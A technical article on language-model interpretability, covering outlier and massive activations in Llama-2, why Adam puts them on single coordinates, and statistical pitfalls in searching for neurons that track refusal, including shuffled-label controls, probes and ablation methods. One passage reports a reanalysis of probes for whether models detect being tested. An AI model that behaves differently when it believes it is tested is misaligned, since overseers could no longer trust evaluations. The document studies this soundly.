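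Llama 2 was not among the eight models, so applying this explanation to coordinate 1,512 is an inference. One strong similarity is that frequent tokens have unusual unembedding weights at coordinate 1,512, as they do at the outlier dimensions in most of the eight models. But nobody has published a typical value of coordinate 1,512 in Llama 2, so we do not know whether it is an outlier dimension. One apparent difference is that most last-layer outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, whereas attention writes heavily to 1,512 throughout the model. Many small additions could build up to an extreme value only at the end, which would fit both facts, but someone would have to measure this.

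### Massive activations are at other coordinates

Llama-2-7B has coordinates with far more extreme values, but 1512 is not one of them. Sun and colleagues found up to four massive activations at a time, all at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In one example, the four were about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 in magnitude, while the median activation was 0.2. These massive activations appear suddenly in the second layer and stay nearly constant until the thirtieth.

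The values also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To find out what these values do, Sun and colleagues intervened only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss. Llama's normal perplexity on their Wikipedia text is 5.47, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

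Setting the four values to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect. But when the researchers set the massive activations to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs large values in those places, but they don't have to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add to their calculations.

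The model seems to use the constants in attention. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In Llama, heads put most of that weight on the tokens with massive activations, a pattern called an attention sink. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit bias values inside the attention layer, no massive activations formed.

A value that is the same on every text cannot track refusal or flattery. Setting it to zero would still stop the model refusing, but only by breaking the model, so someone looking for alignment units could mistake the value's unit for one. Replacing the value with its average shows the mistake, because the model then keeps working and still refuses.

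Sun and colleagues also searched Llama-2-7B for outlier features, an earlier paper's term for coordinates that exceed 6.0 on many tokens and in many layers. They found ten, none at 1,415 or 2,533. They don't list the ten indices, so 1,512 could be one of them.

### The optimiser gives the axes a meaning

The residual stream's axes should be arbitrary, since one can rotate them without changing what the model computes. But large values don't spread out over many coordinates, so something in training must distinguish the axes.

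Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. If the axes are arbitrary, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Their model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. Retraining the model with a normalisation step that treats all coordinates alike did not make the largest values less extreme, and if anything made them more so. They also considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but the evidence was against that explanation.

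The most informative experiment placed a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and the model trained just as well. Kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3, but the vectors the layers worked with, after the rotation was undone, still had extreme coordinates. When each layer had its own rotation, those extremes nearly disappeared too. The layers must therefore share a set of axes for outliers to develop, but the model can train just as well without the outliers lying on the stream's axes.

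That left Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in most language-model training. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

`step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)`

Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. Gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradients become 5 and 0. Adam then moves only the first weight, so its step points in a slightly different direction from before. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, while plain gradient descent's never does.

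Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not test it directly. Caples and Neuhaus tested it on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They measured excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. It rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not favour any axes. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, and for their model it nearly is, but the model is far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and gradient descent is so slow that the same comparison at Llama's size would take a great deal of compute.

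The large-scale evidence isolates the optimiser's effect less clearly. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without extreme coordinates appearing. They replaced Adam with an optimiser called Muon, but they also changed the normalisation and added a projection to the embedding, so the survey warns against attributing the result to the optimiser alone.

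Adam's division also helps to explain why the large coordinates stay large. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a coordinate stays large only if the gradient is strong enough to offset the decay. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) measured both effects in Pythia-410m, a small open model. Before Adam's division, the gradient's effect was about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the decay, which was too weak to keep the coordinates large. After the division, it was stronger than the decay. A gradient that is tiny but always points the same way also has a tiny typical size, so dividing by that size makes the step large.

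The same feature of Adam complicates the explanation of the stripe, because Smith and colleagues used Adam to train the IRM. A gradient ten times as large does not produce steps ten times as large. Adam takes larger steps when the gradient keeps the same sign from one batch of text to the next. Coordinates with large unembedding weights may well have steadier gradients, since their direct effect outweighs the noise from later layers, but the derivation does not prove this. The derivation explains why the blocks agree on an index better than it explains the height of the stripe at 1512.

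### By-product or working part?

If Adam causes the extreme coordinates, they might be a by-product of training with no function. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make models easier to compress, takes this view and calls outlier magnitudes "preventable artifacts". The rotated models that trained just as well support it. But deleting extreme values from a trained model can ruin it, as it did in Llama 2, so models at least come to depend on them.

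Qiu and colleagues argue that these large coordinates let the model scale the rest of the vector up or down. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same root mean square. In a vector of four ones, the root mean square is 1 and nothing changes. If the third entry is raised to 10, the root mean square becomes about 5.1, so the other three shrink to about 0.2. The large entry comes out at about 2, but a gain of 0.004 then reduces it to almost nothing, so its only lasting effect is to make the others smaller. This would explain the tiny gains that the researchers found at such coordinates.

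They tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The ordinary version reached a loss of 1.964, with activations as large as 6,000. Capping activations at 1,000 during training raised the loss slightly, to 1.970, and capping them at 100 made training fail. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so one value can no longer rescale the others, kept activations below 100 but raised the loss to 2.216.

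The strongest evidence came from giving the model another way to do the rescaling. Adding a small gate after each RMSNorm, in a version that already had a gate in its attention layers, let the model scale coordinates up or down directly. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved from 1.957 to 1.951. In a model with 24 billion parameters, the extra gate raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. The rescaling therefore seems useful, and large activations seem to be one clumsy way to achieve it.

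This is easier to reconcile with the Adam result than the word "artefact" suggests. Rotating a vector does not change its root mean square, so a large component spread over thousands of coordinates could rescale the rest just as well as one on a single coordinate. A model may develop a large component to rescale the rest, and Adam may be why that component ends up on a single coordinate. The gains complicate this, because a tiny gain can suppress a large component only if that component sits on one coordinate. If it is spread out, later weights could learn to ignore it instead.

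Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tried to settle the dispute by changing the residual stream. The stream holds both the model's intermediate results and its eventual answer, and massive activations may be a makeshift way to keep the two apart. Vemula's models have two streams, one that layers can overwrite freely and a second that they can only add to. By the end of training, the unembedding takes its input only from the second stream. If this explanation is right, the second stream should not need massive activations.

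It developed them anyway, in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the dominant coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on tokens in general. When Vemula penalised additions to the answer stream more heavily, the ratio rose to 4.7 and the same coordinate was the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula concludes that the feature is functional.

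These results have other possible explanations. The largest coordinate was typically 28.3 times the size of the median coordinate in the ordinary 290-million-parameter model but 7.0 times in the answer stream, so the new design removed much of the outlier. The remaining outlier was at coordinate 22 in both streams. It could have carried over from the working stream, because the answer stream receives its contents from there through a map that starts training as an exact copy. The ordinary model is also an unusual baseline, since its dominant coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere. A fourth version, which normalises the vectors that attention compares, had a ratio of only 6.8 and no concentration on the first token. All four versions reached similar perplexity, so the feature is unlikely to be indispensable, at least at this size.

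McClendon and colleagues support a different function, one that matters only during training. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Normalisation divides those gradients by the token's root mean square, so a very large value in the token limits them. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed as this theory predicts, but it depended on the token's overall size, and the single largest coordinate had no special role.

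Design choices can also make outliers larger, even if they don't determine which coordinates become outliers. In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026), a version of Llama 3.2 that replaces the plain running sum with an attention-weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs had stronger attention sinks and larger outliers than the original.

### Why 1512 and not 1511?

Chance in training most likely determines which index stands out. McClendon and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. In their own 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation was at coordinate 207 with one seed and at 263 with another. In three versions of Pythia-410m, the three largest activations were at 357, 130 and 966; at 110, 345 and 27; and at 424, 584 and 216, with no coordinate repeated.

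Which coordinates stand out is also settled early in training. In one Pythia run of 143,000 steps, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 and remained so. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was first 221, then 308, and then 207 from about step 5,000 onward. After that, the largest coordinates were the same on ten unrelated texts. A small early advantage seems to determine which coordinates end up largest, although the researchers could not explain why some large coordinates later stay large and others shrink.

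These coordinates had massive activations and 1,512 does not, so the comparison is indirect. But Dewage and colleagues found heavily written coordinates like 1,512 in other models too, at a different index in each. In the first LLaMA, which has the same width and the same number of blocks and heads as Llama-2-7B, coordinate 3,840 stands out in the output matrix of all 32 blocks. In Llama 3 8B, coordinate 4,055 stands out in 30 of the 32 blocks. If the architecture determined the index, it should be the same in the first LLaMA and Llama-2-7B. Those two models differ in both training data and random start, so either could explain the different indices.

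Every IRM was attached to the same trained Llama, whose own seed was already fixed. Any chat model or other version fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B's weights would probably inherit coordinate 1512, so finding it in ten such models would be little more evidence than finding it in one.

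## How are neurons that track a behaviour found, and how many appear by chance?

Index 1512 stood out among 4,096 residual coordinates, but a search for a refusal neuron in the MLP layers has far more candidates. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 MLP neurons (12,288 in each of 36 blocks). That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers score every neuron and examine the ones with the highest scores. With so many candidates, some neurons will score high by chance.

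### From two sets of prompts to a ranked list

Most searches start with two sets of prompts, such as 128 requests that the model refuses and 128 that it answers. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records every neuron's activation. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so she has to reduce these to one value, usually the activation at the last token or the average over the prompt. This gives her a table with 256 rows, one per prompt, and 442,368 columns, one per neuron, along with a label for each row.

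The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the refused prompts and its mean on the others. It needs no training, but it tends to rank neurons higher if their activations are generally large. A neuron that averages 40 on one set and 38 on the other scores higher than one that averages 0.5 and 0, even if the first varies by 10 from prompt to prompt and the second by 0.1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation within the sets corrects this. The result, Cohen's d, is 0.2 for the first neuron and 5 for the second. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ranked 98,304 neurons this way to find those that distinguish original prose from AI-written prose. Correlating the activation with a label of 1 or 0 gives the same ranking when the two sets are the same size.

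Another common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher activation than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. If the activations are 3, 2 and 0.5 on three refused prompts and 1, 0 and 0 on three answered ones, the refused prompt is higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means no separation. Values of 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, in opposite directions. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so one huge value can't dominate it, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold.

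All these scores can miss a gated neuron that is strongly positive on some refusals, strongly negative on others and near zero on non-refusals. Its mean activation may be the same for refusals and non-refusals, and its AUROC may be 0.5. Mutual information can detect such a neuron. To estimate it, the researcher sorts the activations into bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label.

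Sparse probing extends the search to small groups of neurons. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show which ones mattered. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to k neurons. They studied more than 100 features of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they typically shortlisted the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without it, chose the best k, trained a simple classifier on those alone and tested it on held-out text. With k set to 1, the method finds single neurons, including one that responds to French.

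Gurnee and colleagues measured each probe's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of true cases it detects. A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision and low recall suggest that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of all French text. The same measures would help researchers tell whether a supposed refusal neuron responds to all mentions of crime or only to requests about weapons.

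### Scores that use the gradient

The scores so far ignore the model's output. An attribution score estimates how much each neuron contributed to it. The researcher chooses an output F, such as the log-probability that the reply begins with "Sorry", and computes:

`score = a × (rate at which F changes as a changes)`

where `a` is the neuron's activation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why this is a reasonable estimate. If F were a straight line in `a`, the score would be exactly how much F falls when the activation drops from `a` to zero. Measuring that fall directly takes one extra run of the model per neuron, or 442,368 runs for each prompt. The gradient provides all the estimates in one forward and one backward pass. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends gradients as a first step when there are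 many candidates.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the score for "Sorry", before conversion to a probability, is 8 points higher than the score for the only alternative, and one neuron supplies the whole difference. The probability of "Sorry" is 0.9997, so small changes in the neuron's activation hardly affect it, and the attribution score is about 0.003. Removing the neuron would make the two words equally likely and lower the log-probability of "Sorry" by 0.69, about 260 times the estimate. When the output measured is the log-probability of "Sorry", a neuron that promotes that word in any context can also get a high score, whether or not it has anything to do with refusing.

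### The best of 442,368 unrelated neurons

Suppose that none of Qwen3-8B's neurons were related to refusal. A neuron's correlation r with the label would still rarely be exactly zero, because the researcher has only a sample of prompts. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes this chance variation easy to calculate:

`z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))`

If a neuron is unrelated to the behaviour, its z over n prompts roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). With 256 prompts, the standard deviation is 1/√253, or 0.063.

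We estimate the best score among 442,368 neurons as the cut-off that one of them should pass on average. Each neuron must then have a 1 in 442,368 chance of passing, which corresponds to 4.73 standard deviations in a normal distribution, counting both tails. The standard deviation of z is 0.063, so the cut-off for z is 4.73 × 0.063, or about 0.30, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.29. With 20 prompts, the standard deviation is 1/√17, or 0.243, so the cut-off for z becomes 1.15 and the correlation 0.82.

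| Prompts | 95% limit for one neuron chosen in advance | Best of 442,368 unrelated neurons | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Correlations are given as absolute values. The first column shows the correlation needed to pass the usual significance test, p < 0.05. About 22,000 unrelated neurons would pass this test by chance, whatever the number of prompts. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of neurons, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%.

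The other scores have the same problem. With 128 prompts in each set, a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.6, which researchers in many fields would call a medium-sized effect, and the best AUROC by chance would be about 0.67. With ten refused and ten answered prompts, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten have the highest activations, and two of them separate the sets perfectly. If there are no ties, about five of the 442,368 unrelated neurons would therefore have an AUROC of 1 or 0.

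These calculations treat the neurons as independent, which they are not. Neurons that rise and fall together give the search fewer separate chances to find a strong correlation by accident. If the 442,368 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones (an invented figure), the strongest correlation expected by chance would be 0.24 over 256 prompts and 0.74 over 20, only a little lower than for 442,368 independent neurons. The average number of false discoveries at p < 0.05 would still be about 22,000, but correlated neurons tend to pass the threshold together, so one search may produce far more than another.

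Dependence between prompts makes the problem worse. If the researcher wrote her 256 prompts by filling in 16 templates, the effective sample size may be closer to 16 than 256, which would raise the highest correlation expected by chance.

### Held-out prompts and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of prompts and measure it on another. A neuron chosen because of a chance correlation has no advantage on the new prompts. If there are 256 new prompts, its correlation should fall within 0.12 of zero 95% of the time. This check is less reliable if the researcher tests many neurons on the second set. Out of 500 neurons unrelated to the behaviour, about 25 would pass at p < 0.05. The researcher should also keep all prompts from one template in the same set.

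Testing on held-out prompts from the same source can still overstate how well a neuron tracks a behaviour. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for units that indicate when a model is copying a website's name or internet address from its prompt. Their "neurons" are a third kind of unit, single numbers in the output of an attention head. In one of their five models, the best of these units separated the held-out prompts perfectly. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on 500 records from an independent source and 500 trivia questions. In three of the five models, the single-unit detector did worse than guessing, with an AUROC below 0.5. Detectors that used whole attention heads stayed at 0.971 or above.

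The other remedy is to shuffle the labels at random, repeat the whole search and record the best score. Doing this 20 times gives 20 best scores that arose by chance. These scores reflect dependence between neurons and oddly distributed activations, which the Fisher calculation ignores. If the best score with the true labels is higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used shuffled labels to check published results on whether models can tell when they are being tested. The original work used directions, which are weighted combinations of many units, and reported the best separation found in any layer. Directions built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Choosing the best of a few dozen layers was enough to produce much of the effect, and a neuron search chooses from thousands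 of times as many candidates.

A stricter comparison replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The 2025 paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, many components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of the review. A correction would remove most of those correlations, but a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can detect words like "awful" even though the network has learned nothing. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because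 the words do correlate with the true labels.

### What else differs between the prompts

Refused requests differ from answered ones in topic, vocabulary and often length. Testing on held-out prompts or shuffling the labels cannot show which difference between the two sets a neuron responds to.

Noël measured how large such differences are in a widely used collection of harmful and harmless instructions. A classifier that uses only which words occur in a prompt, not their order, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.799. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.95 on these prompts therefore separates them less well than the word-based classifier. Researchers should report both baselines next to every neuron's score, since they take very little computation.

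Better negative examples help more. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly detects politicians. If the negative examples are other people's names, the neuron may respond to politics in general, and if they are random words, it may respond to any person. For refusal, the prompts the model answers need to include harmless questions that sound alarming, and the prompts it refuses need to include harmful requests in mild language.

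The chat template can also create misleading correlations. Chat models receive special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. A neuron whose activation is 8 on each of five template tokens and zero everywhere else would average 2 over a 20-token prompt and 0.5 over an 80-token one. Its activation doesn't depend on the content, yet it would separate short requests from long ones, and so refused requests from answered ones if they differ in length. Recording only the last template token before the reply avoids this, as long as every prompt has the same template. In Noël's reanalysis of four models, one model's published score was clearly above the shuffled-label level when the instruction was in the system message, and two other models' scores were clearly above it when the instruction was in the user's message, but no model's score was above it in both formats.

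The wording around a task can also change the result. Noël paired six ways of framing a prompt as a test with six ways of framing it as ordinary use, keeping the tasks identical. Larger models seemed more aware of being tested with 21 of the 36 pairs and less aware with the other 15. Averaging over more wordings made the comparison more reliable, but adding more tasks hardly helped. Noël studied directions, so the size of the effect may differ for neurons, but a neuron search that uses a single phrasing has the same weakness.

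### A good probe can come from a bad ranking

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model's activations don't usefully represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "dog" might be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

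A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random tags its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

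*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural and suit a probe that only memorises, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe got 74.48% on random tags and looked like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests showed the opposite. Control tasks are still standard advice, for example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety.

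A probe on a single neuron can memorise almost nothing because it has only two parameters, a weight and a threshold. The search can still overfit, because it picks the neuron from 442,368 candidates. Repeating the search with shuffled labels is therefore the closest equivalent of a control task.

Researchers often judge a ranking by training a probe on its top units and measuring the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate them, they tested two kinds of probe on the rankings from three methods, the same rankings in reverse, and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good probe working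 with badly chosen units.

Of the three rankings, mean difference was usually the worst at predicting the property but the best at finding units that the model uses. For Spanish gender, Antverg and Belinkov took the top 50 units by mean difference in an early layer and shifted each towards its average for the opposite gender. The model then got 49% of the words wrong, and 37% were the right word with a changed gender. When the top 50 were chosen by a linear probe's weights instead, only 29% changed gender.

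### Which rankings find neurons the model uses?

Antverg and Belinkov worked with residual coordinates in small models. Two 2026 comparisons tested rankings of MLP neurons in larger models, and their results on attribution scores seem at first to conflict.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared eight ways of scoring neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of about a million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They counted a new prompt as explained if removing one of the groups substantially changed the model's prediction, but keeping that group and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

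| Score | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94 |
| Gradient alone | 6.31 |
| Activation alone | 2.72 |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91 |

Activation alone did no better than shuffled groups. It scored each neuron by the raw size of its activation on one prompt, with no second set of prompts for comparison, so this result doesn't count against the difference in means. Shilov and colleagues also tested whether activation × gradient could recover neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. In one layer of 14,336 neurons, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 known for addition, while a random 40 would usually include none.

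*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from activation × gradient. The researchers ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B on Python programming problems and set the top five in each layer to zero. Accuracy on those problems fell from 82% to 10%, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark also fell, from 94% to 2%, so the model needs these neurons for more than programming. The paper's own method favours neurons whose output consistently points in the same direction as their layer's whole output. Zeroing the top five by that score left accuracy at 93% on mathematics and 74% on the original programming problems, but reduced it from 84% to zero on a second programming benchmark. The gap between the two programming benchmarks suggests that the neurons affected something peculiar to the second, perhaps its format, more than the ability to program.

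The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and removing neurons like these could ruin a model. Wang and colleagues got cleaner results once they excluded neurons that also ranked highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Removing the top 1% of the remaining MLP neurons in each layer cut accuracy on the programming problems to 3% but left mathematics at 85%. When they ranked neurons using only the first token of each answer, the same intervention left programming accuracy at 70%. An attribution ranking for refusal likewise needs a comparison set, and the result can depend on which token is used.

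Correlation and intervention also often select different units. Kadir and colleagues ranked the units in their attention heads by mutual information and by the effect of removing each one. The two rankings agreed on the top unit in only one of the five models. Redundancy among the units is one possible reason.

### The same neuron on different texts

Researchers usually name a neuron after whatever the examples that activate it most strongly have in common, so the name can depend on where those examples came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that a single neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex, and that it may show different patterns in different datasets. The same illusion arises with directions in activation space. The paper attributes it partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to the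 datasets, each of which covers only a small share of possible sentences.

Some neurons may be more consistent than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token should be less prone to the illusion, and checks that each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two sources. But in *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) combined chat logs with web pages and found several meanings per MLP neuron in newer models, with an average of about five in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Language models wrote and grouped the descriptions of these meanings, so the exact counts depend on how finely the models divided them.

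A neuron found by comparing harmful and harmless requests has been tested on only one narrow kind of text. The texts that activate it most will nearly all be harmful requests, because the researcher put them in the dataset. Measuring its activation on news, fiction, code and ordinary conversation might show that it responds just as strongly to court reports or medical warnings.

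## What does switching a neuron off, or forcing it on, show?

A search only finds candidate neurons. To test one, researchers change its activation and watch what the model does. One team showed what the sentiment neuron could do, and another later tested how much depended on it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one character at a time. The network was an LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from each character to the next. Its memory held 4,096 numbers, and the sentiment neuron is one of them, so it is neither an MLP neuron nor a residual coordinate.

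Although the training used no labels for favourable or unfavourable reviews, a threshold on this one unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units got 92.88%. Holding the unit at 1 while the network generated new reviews produced lines like "Best hammock ever!". Holding it at −1 produced mostly complaints, though some of those reviews also contained praise. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), describes the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

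Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the unit. They trained classifiers on four collections of reviews, with and without it, and measured accuracy in percent:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
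| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron summarises sentiment very well, but the rest of the memory contains nearly all the same information.

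However, they removed the unit only from the classifier's input and left the language model unchanged. Their result therefore shows that a classifier can work without the unit, but not that the language model can. Testing that would require holding the unit at a neutral value while the model generates text, and checking whether its reviews still have a consistent tone.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

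To switch off a neuron in a running model, researchers must replace its value with another. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its value on a different, randomly chosen text. Each can mislead, as the example of the invented refusal neuron 7,041 shows. Its activation averaged 2.4 on refused requests and 0.1 on the others.

Zero is a natural "off" value for a ReLU neuron, but a gated neuron may rarely be at zero. If its activation stays between 1.5 and 2.5 on all texts, later layers may depend on it as a constant, as they do on the massive activations in Llama 2. Zeroing it then does damage unrelated to what the neuron detects.

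The effect of mean ablation depends on which texts the researcher averages over. If she averages only over refused requests, she holds neuron 7,041 at 2.4, which leaves the refusal signal fully in place. If she averages over both sets, she holds it at about 1.25, a value it may never take without intervention.

Resampling replaces the neuron's value with one it really produced on another text, but that value carries information about the other text. For example, putting a value from a bomb-making request into a recipe request could cause a refusal. The outcome also depends on which text is drawn, so one draw per prompt is not enough.

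*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from ablating a component. "Deletion" is the loss of the component's information about the text. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the text as if it were a different text or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that changes the model's predictions least. No constant carries any information about the text, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must be spoofing.

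The test used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. About 89% of the damage from zeroing that component was therefore due to spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the share could be quite different for a single neuron.

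The methods ranked differently in a comparison on smaller units. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen units inside the attention heads of four models. With half of these units ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. Setting each unit to its most common value kept accuracy slightly higher, at 51.3%. Zero ablation probably did so little harm because most of these units have values centred on zero.

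Resampling did the most damage in Pochinkov and colleagues' study, whereas Li and Janson found that zeroing did, probably because the set-ups differed. Li and Janson replaced one component at a time with its value on a similar sentence, while Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half the units at once with values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

The choice of ablation method can also change which parts of a model seem to matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested a proposed circuit, a set of components supposed to perform a task by itself. The circuit scored lower when everything outside it was replaced with resampled values rather than averages. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.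 A claim that a neuron is necessary is more convincing if it holds under at least two kinds of ablation.

### Why a null result does not prove irrelevance

A neuron can seem irrelevant because others carry the same signal. Shilov and colleagues measured this redundancy in a group of six neurons that leads Llama-3.1-8B to predict "an" before a vowel. In the six layers that contain these neurons, they ablated all other MLP neurons except a few that are important for nearly all text. They then ablated members of the group and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

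Removing any one of the six barely changed the divergence, which stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. This was true even of the neuron with the strongest effect on its own. Someone who removed the six only one at a time would conclude that none matters. In another group, which copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy evidently varies a lot between groups, so after a null result researchers should try removing several candidates together.

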